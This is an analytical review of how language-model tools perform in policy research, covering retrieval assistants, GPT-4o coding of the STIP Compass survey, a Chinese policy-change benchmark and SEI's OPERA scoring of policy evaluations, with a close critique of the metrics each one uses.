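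Results for other research tools suggest such a test is worth running. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy. These tools search the open web, so AVA's vetted library and final check may well give it an advantage, but AVA has no comparable figure.

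### Better retrieval without better answers

AVA's designers put a lot of effort into retrieval, reasonably assuming that better passages lead to better answers. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, using AGORA, a collection of 947 laws, standards and other documents about AI policy. They wrote 300 questions from factual statements in expert commentary, so they knew the correct answers.

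They started with a standard search model and a small language model, Mistral 7B. They trained the search model on questions that were each paired with one relevant and one irrelevant passage, and trained the language model to prefer answers that people had chosen. The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral without retrieval | 0.581 |
| Mistral with standard search | 0.605 |
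| Mistral with improved search | 0.580 |
| Retrained Mistral with standard search | 0.601 |
| Retrained Mistral with improved search | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval or web search | 0.777 |

The improved search did better on some measures of retrieval. In the best version, mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.64 to 0.75. This measure gives 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Yet answers were no more accurate than with no retrieval. With 300 questions, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, so the results don't show that better search made answers worse. Switching to a much larger model made far more difference, and GPT-5.4 itself now has stronger successors.

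The retrieval scores may be part of the explanation. The system passes the top 20 passages to the language model. The standard search found 59% of the known relevant passages within its top 20, while the three retrained versions found 48% to 51%. Training had improved the top of the list but made the rest worse. The comparison somewhat favours the standard search, though, because the researchers used it to find the passages they then marked as relevant.

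Other errors arose because the collection lacked the right document, and a closely similar passage can make a wrong answer look well supported. When asked how South Korea's public sector was expected to speed up AI adoption, the system found nothing relevant from South Korea and instead presented passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia as South Korean policy. When asked about the 2026 American defence act, it retrieved earlier years' acts, and some versions of the system presented them as the 2026 act.

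AVA's final check should catch mistakes like these, since a passage about Singapore doesn't support a claim about South Korea. Only an accuracy test could show whether it does so reliably.

### A library from one institution

Karnatak and colleagues make a good case for a curated library. They argue that the open web has text to support almost any claim, so verifiable evidence is what is scarce. Search tools built for academic papers rely on identifiers and citation links that field evaluations and policy notes often lack, so these tools miss much of what development staff use. Users also know and trust the Bank's reports. When AVA declines to answer too often, its developers can see which questions went unanswered and add suitable reports, as they did in July.

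However, that method adds more of the Bank's reports, not other institutions' views. The Bank funds many of the programmes it writes about. An official who asks AVA whether a Bank-backed pension reform worked will get an answer based on the Bank's own reports, without any independent study or local criticism that the Bank didn't publish. The answer may be one-sided even if every citation is correct. Refusals don't prevent this, because AVA abstains when it has too little evidence, not when all of it comes from one side. The developers concede that they may favour formal documents over other kinds of knowledge, such as oral testimony.

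An answer can also leave out evidence that is in the library. AVA cites five documents on average, which is plenty for a fact about one country but may be too few for judging whether school meals raise attendance. The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* measured this problem in ImpactAI, a different tool that draws on randomised trials. The researchers counted how many of the trials in each of 29 systematic reviews ImpactAI could find, excluding trials that weren't in its database. A search by catalogue labels found 45% on average. A search by meaning, with a language model screening the 2,500 closest results, found 85%, and the two combined found 88%. The deeper search took a median of 77 seconds instead of 6.

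Better retrieval made a large difference here but none in the AGORA experiment, probably because one good passage can be enough to show what a law requires, while a fair estimate of a policy's effect needs nearly all the trials. The ImpactAI test measured only which trials the search found, not how much the answers improved.

### The limits on the OECD's assistant

The OECD chose a narrower task for AI Recap (AIR), its assistant for questions about AI policy. According to the OECD's *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (2024), AIR answers only if a document in its collection explicitly states the answer. It takes questions in English and doesn't combine or analyse documents. The user picks a document from a list of likely ones, and AIR answers from it and shows the original page alongside the answer. A user could ask about the skills commitments in Kenya's AI strategy, but AIR isn't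 meant to compare that strategy with Ghana's.

The system let the user pick the document partly because its search was unreliable. The search put the right document first for 73% of questions about policies from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, 57% for a wider range of countries, and 35% for the OECD's own publications. These figures may slightly understate its accuracy, because another document could contain the same answer. Still, a system that automatically used the top result would often have answered from the wrong document.

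AIR also refuses some questions for diplomatic reasons. OECD analysts listed 46 topics it should avoid and 34 it should treat with caution, though they had disagreed about which response was right for about half of the test questions. The filters blocked nearly all of the 496 test questions on topics to avoid. They also blocked all 83 questions that contained a false assumption, which a model may otherwise accept and build on.

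In a test, 12 analysts answered 75% of questions correctly with AIR, compared with 58% using either Google and ChatGPT or the OECD's existing websites. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that AIR helps. All of them rated AIR's responses as correct, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether they would reach the right answer.

The OECD concluded that such systems were not precise or reliable enough to work on their own in high-stakes policy analysis. AIR ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better, but the OECD kept the one-document design for its newer Toolkit. Most of the officials it interviewed preferred summaries of single documents, and it considers combined summaries harder to verify. Under AIR's *Terms of Use*, the OECD does not independently verify the accuracy of the information and accepts no liability for reliance on it, so users have to check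 it themselves.

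## STIP Compass: using a language model to record and track national policies

STIP Compass is a database of science, technology and innovation policies, from research grants to tax relief for inventive companies, run jointly by the European Commission and the OECD. It records each policy once, in a table that anyone can sort, count and compare by country, whereas AVA and AIR go back to the documents each time somebody asks a question.

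People use the database largely to count and compare policies. Science|Business' *As the EU gets serious about protecting its research*, for example, used it to report that 41 countries had 250 policies on research security, such as measures against foreign interference. The OECD's *STIP Compass data story* lists an OECD outlook that compares countries' policy instruments, themes and target groups. If a language model fills in the database, its recurring errors and omissions will affect comparisons like these.

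### The survey and the pilot

Government officials supply the entries by answering a survey every two years. The 2025 edition had 54 questions and brought the database to 8,700 policy initiatives from 64 countries and territories (Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues, 2025, *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data*). An initiative must pursue a public goal in science or innovation, aim to change what people or organisations do, and last for some time, so a one-off event doesn't count. Officials describe each initiative and its objectives, link to web pages about it, and choose codes from fixed lists for its policy instrument (such as a grant or tax relief), target groups and policy themes.

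This is a lot of work, so the survey comes filled in with the country's previous answers, which a national contact point checks and updates, according to an OECD consultation paper (2024). Lopez and Howoldt write that OECD staff then review every response.

VTT, a Finnish research organisation, worked with the OECD to test whether GPT-4o could do some of the officials' work. The project ran from May to September 2024, according to VTT's *STIP Compass LLM*, and Cole and colleagues published the results in 2026. The pilot covered Canada, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye.

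The OECD first scraped the text of the web pages that officials had linked to in their answers. The researchers discarded any initiative with fewer than 200 tokens of text. GPT-4o could process about 128,000 tokens at once, so when an initiative had more than 120,000, they split its text into chunks of 50,000. The model summarised each chunk and then combined the summaries into one.

GPT-4o then answered the survey questions from the text or the combined summary. For instruments, its instructions listed 28 codes, and it had to return every relevant one with a short reason. It also wrote a description and the objectives, and looked for a start date, a budget and any evaluation.

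Finally, a second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer 1 or 0 on whether the text supported it and whether it followed the instructions. This filter can catch made-up answers, but two copies of the same model are likely to misread a passage in the same way. The filter also can't detect codes that the model should have added, because it checks only the answers given.

The coding involves judgement, as a sample entry shows. The entry, for a Canadian directive on automated decisions by federal bodies, lists the target groups as national government, civil society and "firms of any size". The excerpt printed with it mentions companies only as contracted vendors, so careful coders might disagree about whether to include them.

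The experiments cost €446.84, or about 53 cents for each of the 845 initiatives in the results. But officials had already found the initiatives and the web pages, so the pilot tested whether a model can record known policies, not whether it can discover new ones.

### What counted as overlap

GPT-4o and the officials assigned at least one code in common to 85% of initiatives for instruments, 95% for target groups and 84% for themes. Cole and colleagues report this overlap as 84% to 95% "agreement", which makes it sound stronger than it is.

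Suppose an official codes a programme as "grants for business" and "loans", while the model codes it as "grants for business", "equity financing", "networking platforms" and "public awareness campaigns". That counts as an overlap, although the model missed one of the official's codes and added three of its own.

Researchers usually score this kind of task with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's codes that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found. If the official's codes are treated as correct, precision here is 1/4 and recall is 1/2. A model can push recall up by adding more codes, but its precision will usually fall. The F1 score combines the two in a way that penalises a low value of either:

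$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared codes}}{\text{official's codes} + \text{model's codes}}.$$

For this programme F1 is 2/6, or 0.33.

The published totals limit how high F1 could have been for the whole pilot. Officials assigned 1,281 instrument codes and GPT-4o assigned 2,336. The two can't share more than 1,281 codes, so even if the model found every code the officials chose,

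$$F_1 \le \frac{2 \times 1{,}281}{1{,}281 + 2{,}336} \approx 0.71.$$

At least 1,055 of the model's instrument codes, or 45%, had no counterpart in the officials' answers. The overlap figures also give a minimum. If 85% of the 845 initiatives share at least one instrument code, there are at least about 715 shared codes, which puts F1 at 0.40 or more. The same calculation for target groups and themes gives these ranges:

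| | Initiatives with any overlap | Officials' codes | Model's codes | Possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 85% | 1,281 | 2,336 | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| Target groups | 95% | 3,828 | 4,727 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| Themes | 84% | 1,895 | 3,013 | 0.29 to 0.77 |

The 95% for target groups is the highest of the three figures but the least informative. Officials and the model each chose about five target groups per initiative from a list of some 33, and two random picks of five would share at least one group 59% of the time. For instruments, where one chose two codes and the other three from a list of 28, random picks would overlap only about 21% of the time, so the 85% there is real evidence that the model understood the pages.

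Accuracy also varied a lot from code to code. GPT-4o and the officials agreed most on codes with a clear meaning, such as tax relief for companies that invest in research. They agreed least on broad ones, such as "firms of any age", and on procurement programmes for research. A ministry could reasonably let a model fill in the clear codes and have people do the rest.

The written answers differed more. GPT-4o graded these comparisons too, and found high overlap for 74% of descriptions. For objectives, it found full overlap in about 1% of cases, high overlap in 41%, low overlap in 22% and none in about 36%. Cole and colleagues explain that the model tended to describe how a programme works, while officials wrote about what it is for. That difference matters when judging later whether policies worked, as OPERA does, because a grant scheme can pay out all its money on time without achieving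 its aim.

### Why a score of 98% doesn't show that the codes are right

The pilot also produced a much higher score, an F1 of 98%, when a retrained GPT-4o was tested on predicting codes that GPT-4o had originally assigned. The researchers trained several models on most of these codes and tested them on the rest, repeating the process with different parts of the data held back (cross-validation). A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, did almost as well as the retrained GPT-4o.

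But this test used GPT-4o's own codes as the correct answers. If GPT-4o added "firms of any size" whenever a page mentioned a company, a model trained on its codes would learn to do the same and get a perfect score on the held-back pages, even if the code was wrong every time. The 98% therefore shows that GPT-4o applied the codes consistently enough for another model to learn the pattern. Against the officials' instrument codes, the same coding can't score above 71%.

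Cole and colleagues used this test because they had no complete set of verified answers. Consistency has some value for a database, though it can't replace checking the answers for accuracy. A consistent error affects every country in a similar way, so one correction can fix it everywhere.

### Policies without usable web pages

All these results exclude initiatives with too little text to analyse. In the table below, "too little text" means that an initiative had no link or that its pages yielded fewer than 200 tokens. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

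| Country | Too little text | Enough text, but no instrument found | Usable | Number usable | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30% | 6% | 64% | 149 | 230 |
| Finland | 32% | 11% | 57% | 80 | 140 |
| Germany | 25% | 7% | 68% | 193 | 280 |
| South Korea | 27% | 20% | 53% | 146 | 280 |
| Spain | 31% | 13% | 56% | 142 | 250 |
| Türkiye | 47% | 12% | 41% | 135 | 330 |

Türkiye had the most initiatives of the six countries in the survey data, but it comes fifth in the set that the model could code. In that set, Germany has 43% more policies than Türkiye, whereas officials had reported about 16% more for Türkiye than for Germany. The error comes from the state of the two countries' links and web pages, not their policies.

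Dividing by the usable share would correct the totals, but not comparisons of the kinds of policies countries have. Ministries probably publish more about large national programmes than about small or discontinued ones. If so, a country with many missing pages will seem to rely more on large programmes than it does. A better model can't fix this, because the text is missing. Where text was available, GPT-4o's instrument codes overlapped with the officials' for 88% of initiatives in both Türkiye and South Korea, compared with 80% in Germany, so there is no sign that it handled Türkiye's and South Korea's pages worse.

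The exclusions also inflate the headline figures. The 845 initiatives are only about 56% of the total, and they exclude those for which the model had enough text but found no instrument. GPT-4o supplied at least one of the officials' instrument codes for roughly 47% of all initiatives. An official who used it to prepare the survey would still have to fill in much of the form without its help.

### Officials' answers as the standard

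So far this section has treated the officials' answers as correct, but they are not always. Tomoe and colleagues caution that the survey data are self-reported and that some countries give fuller answers than others. In the 2025 edition, 19% of initiatives still lacked an estimated budget. An official with a hundred initiatives to enter may choose only the most obvious instrument for each, in which case some of GPT-4o's extra codes, of which there were at least 1,055, were right and the official's answer was incomplete. Officials also know things about a programme that its web page leaves out, so the model can miss a correct code because it lacks that information.

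The pilot can't separate these cases. Specialists would have to judge the disputed codes without knowing whether an official or the model had assigned them. It would also help to have two officials code the same initiatives independently, because a model can't be expected to agree with officials more than they agree with each other.

Such a test is getting harder to run. The 2025 survey was the first to include an AI tool that filled in parts of the form in advance. If officials leave most of a model's suggestions in place, their answers will agree with the model more often, whether or not the suggestions are good. For a fair test, the OECD would need a sample of initiatives for which officials never see the suggestions.

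### Detecting that a policy has changed

A correct entry goes out of date when the government changes the policy. To keep it current, software has to compare newer documents with older ones and work out how the policy has changed. This can be hard when a government explains the change in different terms from the original policy. China introduced its zero-COVID rules in 2020 as epidemic control, but justified lifting them in 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability. A program that matched documents by topic could miss the connection.

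Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, tested language models on this task. They collected 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from Chinese government documents, each with an earlier and a later directive, and had people trained in policy analysis label every pair. The coder first decides whether both directives govern the same policy domain, such as one programme or one set of rules. If they don't, the pair is irrelevant. If they do, the coder chooses what the later directive does:

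| Label | Meaning | Pairs | Example from the coding guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Continues the policy | 255 | A city reissues its notice on work-injury benefits for a new year |
| Expansion | Widens it or makes it stricter | 171 | A ministry adds staffing standards to its rules for village water supply |
| Restriction | Narrows or relaxes it | 176 | Guangdong exempts named steel mills from a special electricity price |
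| Reversal | Repeals it or undoes a major part | 127 | A city repeals its measures to help companies list on the stock exchange |
| Irrelevant | Concerns a different policy | 271 | Two cities each regulate their own gas supply |

Asking about the domain first stops coders from dismissing a difficult pair as irrelevant merely because the wording has changed.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

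$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two experts who independently labelled 119 of the pairs gave the same label 75.6% of the time. Both used "irrelevant" so often that they would have matched on about 48% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.53.

Leading models from 2025 did much worse without examples to learn from. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model that anyone can download, by training it further on example pairs that the experts had labelled. They tested it only on pairs from documents it had not seen in this training.

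| Model | Labelled pairs used in training | Correct labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 42% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 43% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 44% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 44% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 39% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 47% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 58% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | about 800 | 63% | 0.52 |

With only 50 labelled pairs, the small model overtook all four of the large ones. Putting five worked examples in the instructions helped GPT-5 only slightly, and giving models longer extracts didn't help. For a ministry with a few experts and a specific question, a few weeks of careful labelling may be more worthwhile than subscribing to a larger model.

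However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models, because the human coders had a detailed guide while the models' instructions contained one short line per label. The instructions defined "irrelevant" as "different topics", which gives a model no reason to separate two cities' gas rules. A fair test would give the full guide to these models' newer successors.

Chang and colleagues compare kappas from two different tests when they conclude that fine-tuning brought the small model (0.524) up to the level of the human experts (0.527). The experts' kappa measures how well they agreed with each other on 119 pairs under a strict rule about what counts as the same policy, while the model's measures how well it matched the labels on all 1,000 pairs, and those labels came largely from an earlier, looser rule. When the two experts applied the strict rule, they agreed with the earlier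 labels on whether a pair was related at all only 43% to 45% of the time.

One coder later relabelled part of the benchmark under the strict rule. On the 117 pairs with a usable label, the fine-tuned model's kappa was 0.11 and GPT-5's was 0.26. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that the fine-tuned model had learnt one version of the coding rule rather than how to recognise policy change in general. If an office changes its definitions, it has to relabel and retrain. This can work. After the researchers relabelled 60 pairs as "irrelevant", mostly because one city can't amend another's policy, a retrained model scored 0.53 on the corrected labels.

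Some kinds of change are also much harder to detect than others. For reversals, the fine-tuned model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74%, partly because repeals usually contain a word such as "repeal" near the start. For restrictions, where a policy is narrowed, precision was 52% and recall 57%, so about half of the restrictions the model flagged were false and it missed over 40% of the real ones. Experts also find it hard to tell whether a policy has continued, widened or narrowed. In the 20 cases where both experts chose one of these three, they agreed on which in only seven.

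In real archives these changes are rare. The researchers' initial sample of 300 pairs contained six restrictions and no reversals, so they searched specifically for more to build the benchmark. They also ran the model on 20,000 pairs of newly collected documents and read ten of the changes it had flagged with high confidence. Eight were right, which is encouraging for a tool that suggests documents for an analyst to read, but this check doesn't measure how many changes the model missed.

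The study also counts changes in Chinese AI policy since 2013. The model labelled 1,147 pairs as expansions, 86 as restrictions and 18 as reversals. Chang and colleagues take this mixture as evidence against the view that China has steadily tightened its AI policy, but their definitions don't support that reading because "expansion" includes stricter obligations. A new subsidy for AI companies and a new duty to register algorithms would both count as expansions. To tell whether regulation is getting tighter, a policymaker would need separate labels for support and control.

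### Four ways to read 63 documents

In the STIP pilot and the Chinese benchmark, people chose the list of labels before a model processed any documents. An official reading consultation responses often has no such list and wants to find the main themes. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of identifying themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI from 2017 to 2024. Leam (2026) summarises the results in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

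| Method | What it produced | Quotations to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The standard for depth | Yes, from close reading |
| A topic model grouped words that often occur together | 14 rough topics | No |
| Analysts worked with a customised GPT-4 in a chat window | 713 codes, from which people built 12 themes | Yes, for every code |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, reduced to nine | Yes, for every code |

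A code here is a short label for one idea in a passage. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), an earlier paper on the same documents, includes a sample of the codes from the customised GPT-4. One code, "Regulation of Autonomous Weapons", is paired with a quotation in which the Secretary-General calls for international law to prohibit machines that kill without human involvement. A reader can check in seconds whether the quotation fits the label.

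All four methods identified the same broad subjects: human rights, ethics, security, international cooperation and sustainable development. The experts also noticed unstated assumptions and connections in the documents that the models missed. The study used the experts' reading as its standard for depth, so it could hardly have found another method deeper. The number of codes doesn't measure quality either, because 713 codes may divide the same ideas more finely than 473 do.

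The methods differed more in which steps people had to do. Analysts using the chat window built the themes themselves and had to watch for spurious output and for instructions the model followed inconsistently. The script ran without human involvement, but it processed each document separately and so produced many near-duplicate themes. Two more rounds of merging reduced the themes from 57 to nine. The researchers wrote the merging rules and checked the remaining themes against the quotations.

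Those rules can change what a minister reads. If themes found in fewer than five documents are merged into larger ones, autonomous weapons might disappear into "security", and a briefing based on the nine themes would never mention them, though all its quotations would be accurate. Turobov and Coyle therefore want each department's accountable official to approve the method, and each analysis to have a written protocol setting out the model's role, the steps and the requirement for quotations. They recommend the chat-window method as the default, with the model suggesting codes and analysts developing the themes.

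Both methods that used GPT sent the documents to an outside company. This is harmless for published UN reports, but confidentiality rules may forbid it for a government's internal papers. A department in that position would have to run a model on its own computers, settle for a topic model without quotations, or have people read everything.

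## OPERA: scoring the success of past policies in 116 countries

STIP Compass records which policies a country has, but not how well they worked. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) is trying to record that in a database called OPERA (Outcomes and Process Evidence from Reviews and Audits). *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) explains how SEI turned 1,533 independent audits and 631 policy evaluations into 81,758 short summaries and gave each document a score from 0 to 100. The 2,164 documents cover 21 sectors in 116 countries and the European Union.

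A high score means that a report describes a lot of success. It doesn't show that the policy caused that success, and a low score doesn't show that the policy failed.

SEI built OPERA because a large and growing body of evaluations contains lessons that nobody has time to collect by hand. Kappe and Dzebo (2025) write in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?* that they want to find out which conditions and ways of working make policies succeed in different countries.

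### From reports to summaries

SEI's software first removes headers, footers and margin text from each PDF, extracts tables and figures separately, and merges the results into one text file. This step raised the average number of summaries per document from 21 to 35, and the finished database averages about 38 per document.

The SEI AI Reader, a tool that runs on language models such as ChatGPT, then looks for 14 kinds of information. Five describe the evaluation, including the policy's objective and the method the evaluators used. Four concern results, and five concern process (how the government designed the policy and carried it out). For each finding, the Reader writes a summary and a justification for including it. In an invented audit of a youth employment scheme, one summary might be "The scheme placed 8,500 young people in work against a target of 10,000 (p. 34)."

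Dzebo and Kappe report about 85% agreement between the Reader and human coding in a pilot with four documents. They ran the Reader about ten times on each document, rewriting their questions and instructions to bring its answers closer to their own. Because they measured agreement on these same documents, the figure is probably higher than it would be on new ones. Four documents are also little evidence for trusting summaries of 2,164.

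In the pilot, Kappe and Dzebo saw no invented facts, probably because they had told the Reader to give page references and direct quotations. The Reader largely matched the researchers in identifying questions that a document didn't answer. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since the researchers didn't always agree with each other and the Reader sometimes found things they had missed. But its answers varied between runs, with consistency of 69% to 90% across the four documents. The researchers suggested running every document twice to catch unusual results, though they don't mention a second run in their later brief.

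### Nine classifiers

Software can't add up prose summaries, so SEI trained nine classifiers, one for each results and process variable. Each labels a summary with a rating such as "effective" or "partially effective", or with "No Data" if the summary doesn't support a judgement. SEI chose small classifiers over a large language model because they cost less, use less energy and give the same answer every time.

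A program called an encoder converts the summary into a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each label. General-purpose encoders treat "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical, so SEI trained two of them further on 8,852 pairs of texts. This training treats each pair only as alike or different, so it is poor at teaching an encoder that "partially effective" lies between "effective" and "not effective".

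Giving the classifiers the Reader's justification as well as its summary raised accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. But the classifiers don't receive the original report, so if the language model misread a page, its summary and justification will probably contain the same mistake, and the classifiers can't detect it.

SEI tested the classifiers on summaries from documents that it had kept out of their training:

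| Variable | Roughly what it covers | Correct labels | 95% interval | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether the policy met its aims | 78.6% | 68.7–86.0% | 84 |
| Efficiency | Whether the results justified the cost | 88.1% | 78.2–93.8% | 67 |
| Outcomes and impact | Whether conditions improved | 90.1% | 81.7–94.9% | 81 |
| Attribution | Whether the policy was the cause | 80.4% | 71.6–86.9% | 102 |
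| Agenda-setting | Whether there was agreement to act | 79.7% | 68.8–87.5% | 69 |
| Formulation | Whether the policy was well drafted | 86.6% | 77.6–92.3% | 82 |
| Content coherence | Whether it fitted with other policies | 89.2% | 80.7–94.2% | 83 |
| Implementation | Whether officials carried it out well | 82.6% | 73.2–89.1% | 86 |
| Engagement | Whether it involved the people affected | 87.7% | 78.7–93.2% | 81 |

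These percentages correspond to 622 correct labels out of 735, or about 85%. Accuracy is lowest for effectiveness, where more than one label in five is wrong, and this is probably the variable that matters most to an official choosing a policy. The test covers only the labelling, and some summaries will misrepresent the report, so the share of summaries that are both faithful and correctly labelled is probably below 85%.

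Several figures in the 2026 brief conflict with each other:

| | Figure given | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 85%, the average of the nine results above |
| Accuracy for agenda-setting | 100% | 79.7% |
| Number of documents | 2,164 | 2,839 |
| Number of summaries | 81,758 | 85,211, the sum of the three categories |

The text and the tables may describe different versions of the system. For example, according to the text, further training made the encoders worse at judging outcomes and coherence, yet the accuracy table lists further-trained encoders for both. The 85% figure is the better one to use because it is reported with test sizes and intervals. A later copy of the brief fills in two missing values in another table but resolves none of these conflicts.

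Anyone with the OPERA dataset could check the two counts by counting its rows, but SEI would have to confirm which accuracy figures apply to the system it used. Dzebo and Kappe leave the main findings, including the number of documents in each tier, to a third brief, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### From labels to a score

Each label is worth a fixed number of points:

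| Variable | Best label | Middle | Poor | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 90 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Efficiency | 90 | – | 20 | 5 |
| Outcomes and impact | 95 | – | 20 | 5 |
| Attribution | 95 | – | 20 | 5 |
| Agenda-setting | 90 | 60 | – | 5 |
| Formulation | 90 | 60 | – | 5 |
| Content coherence | 90 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Implementation | 90 | – | 10 | 5 |
| Engagement | 90 | – | – | 5 |

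These numbers are design choices. No measurement shows that partial success should score two thirds as much as full success, and another team could reasonably have given it 45 points instead of 60.

The software then weights each summary by the classifier's confidence, which it sorts into four levels: Strong, Moderate, Weak and Unclear. Less accurate classifiers need a higher probability before the software treats their labels as reliable. A summary of fewer than 20 words can't count as Strong, and the software replaces a doubtful top label with "No Data".

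Suppose a classifier reads the summary about the 8,500 jobs as "partially effective" when a person would have called it "effective". If $w$ is the weight for its confidence level, the summary's contribution falls by

$$w \times (90 - 60) = 30w.$$

Dzebo and Kappe don't publish the weights. If Strong counted in full and Moderate counted half, the contribution would fall from 90 to 60 at Strong confidence, or from 45 to 30 at Moderate. The error would be smaller in points at Moderate, but the summary would lose a third of its value either way.

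The effect on the document's total score depends on the rest of the formula. The four results variables together contribute up to 50 points, as do the five process variables. The results variables don't count equally, but if they did, effectiveness would be worth up to 12.5 points. A document with one confident effectiveness summary would then get 11.25 points for "effective" and 7.5 for "partially effective", a loss of 3.75. If the software averaged five such summaries, misreading one would lower the score by only 0.75 points.

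That small loss can still matter because SEI sorts scores into five tiers: Elite (90 and above), Gold (75–89), Good (50–74), Moderate (25–49) and Poor (below 25). A document that drops from 76 to 72.25 moves from Gold to Good. It could also lose part of the bonus of up to 10 points that documents receive for top labels in several variables. If the misread summary had the document's only top label, the document's score would be capped below the highest tiers.

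Errors can distort the score more when a variable has no middle label. If an audit finds that a programme's implementation was decent but slow, the classifier must choose between "effective" (90), "not effective" (10) and "No Data".

For each process stage, the software uses only the strongest evidence in the document, much as Policy Atlas gives a theme its best document's score. This lets one false top label outweigh many correct ones. Suppose a report contains ten unfavourable summaries about implementation, and the classifier has a 5% chance of misreading each as "effective". If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

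$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

SEI reduces this risk by giving less weight to uncertain labels and lowering the scores of long documents with many summaries. It is unclear how well these adjustments work, because Dzebo and Kappe report accuracy only for single labels and do not compare the final scores with experts' judgements of whole reports.

Without the weights, outsiders can't recalculate a score from the brief either. A similar Global Footprint Network project, which used AI to grade 40 countries' economic strategies, is easier to check because *Overshoot Ready?* (Wackernagel, Kostka and Lin, 2026) makes the grading rubric and prompts available.

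### What a high or low score means

A policy can score low just because the report on it is incomplete. Each of the five process stages can earn up to 10 points, and only a quarter of documents cover all five. With the best label for every stage it covers, a report on all five gets 45 points, while a report on three gets 27, assuming a missing stage earns nothing. That 18-point difference is enough to move a document from Gold to Good, even if the government handled the two missing stages perfectly. A country whose auditors write thorough reports may therefore seem to run better policies than one whose auditors write short ones.

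Dzebo and Kappe designed the score to identify well-evidenced success, and they warn that below the top two tiers a low score may reflect failure, incomplete reporting or both. They have developed a separate classification for studying why policies fail.

High scores need just as much caution, because an improvement that followed a policy may have had another cause. Andrew Leigh (2026), in *Randomising our way to better policy*, points out that many promising policies fail rigorous tests. In OPERA, only the attribution variable directly addresses this problem. Take a document with the best label for everything except attribution, where it has "weak or no attribution". With equal weights and full confidence, its score before bonuses would be

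$$50 \times \frac{0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.20}{4} + 45 \approx 82.$$

That puts it in the Gold tier, although the report has little or no evidence that the policy caused the improvement. With strong attribution, it would score about 91. This matters more because 71% of the documents are audits, which often check whether a programme met its targets and spent its money properly, not whether it caused the results.

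The score also depends on when the evaluation took place. Andrews (2021), in *Successful Failure in Public Policy Work*, found that the most common result in a large sample of policies was "successful failure", where a policy delivers short-term products but never solves the underlying problem. An evaluation after one year could give such a policy top labels for effectiveness and implementation. *Whose Success Counts* describes Australia's carbon price as a brief environmental and administrative success that ended in political failure, because the scheme was repealed after the government lost the 2013 election. None of OPERA's nine variables directly measures whether a policy lasted.

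Comparisons between sectors are even harder. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, wanted to compare aid organisations by the impact of their projects. In *Bracing for Impact*, Wickstead and Ritchie (2026) explain that no measure of impact is comparable across sectors, so they are developing a way to assess how well organisations design projects instead. OPERA puts 21 sectors on one scale, but a score of 80 doesn't represent the same amount of good for a vaccination programme as for a railway.

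### Policies that nobody evaluated

OPERA can include only policies that someone has evaluated or audited, which could mislead an official who uses it to choose between options. Suppose 100 governments have tried wage subsidies and 100 have tried job training. Training works more often, but governments that pay wage subsidies mostly commission evaluations when the scheme seems to be going well:

| | Wage subsidies | Job training |
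|---|---|---|
| Schemes that worked | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Successes with an evaluation | 24 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Failures with an evaluation | 14 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| Success rate among evaluated schemes | 24 of 38 (63%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Even if OPERA scored every report perfectly, wage subsidies would look better. Adding more reports wouldn't help if governments kept choosing what to evaluate in the same way. The bias can also run in the other direction, since auditors may pick programmes they suspect are in trouble. Coverage also varies by place. 3ie (2026), an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, found that studies of food security programmes were unevenly spread across regions and approaches.

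Teacher evaluation in the United States shows how much the choice of cases can matter. According to *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, evaluations led to meaningful gains in pupils' achievement in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, DC, but to little or none in 44 state systems, in Houston and in a well-funded trial at seven sites. A database with reports only from the four successful cities would make the policy look like a safe choice.

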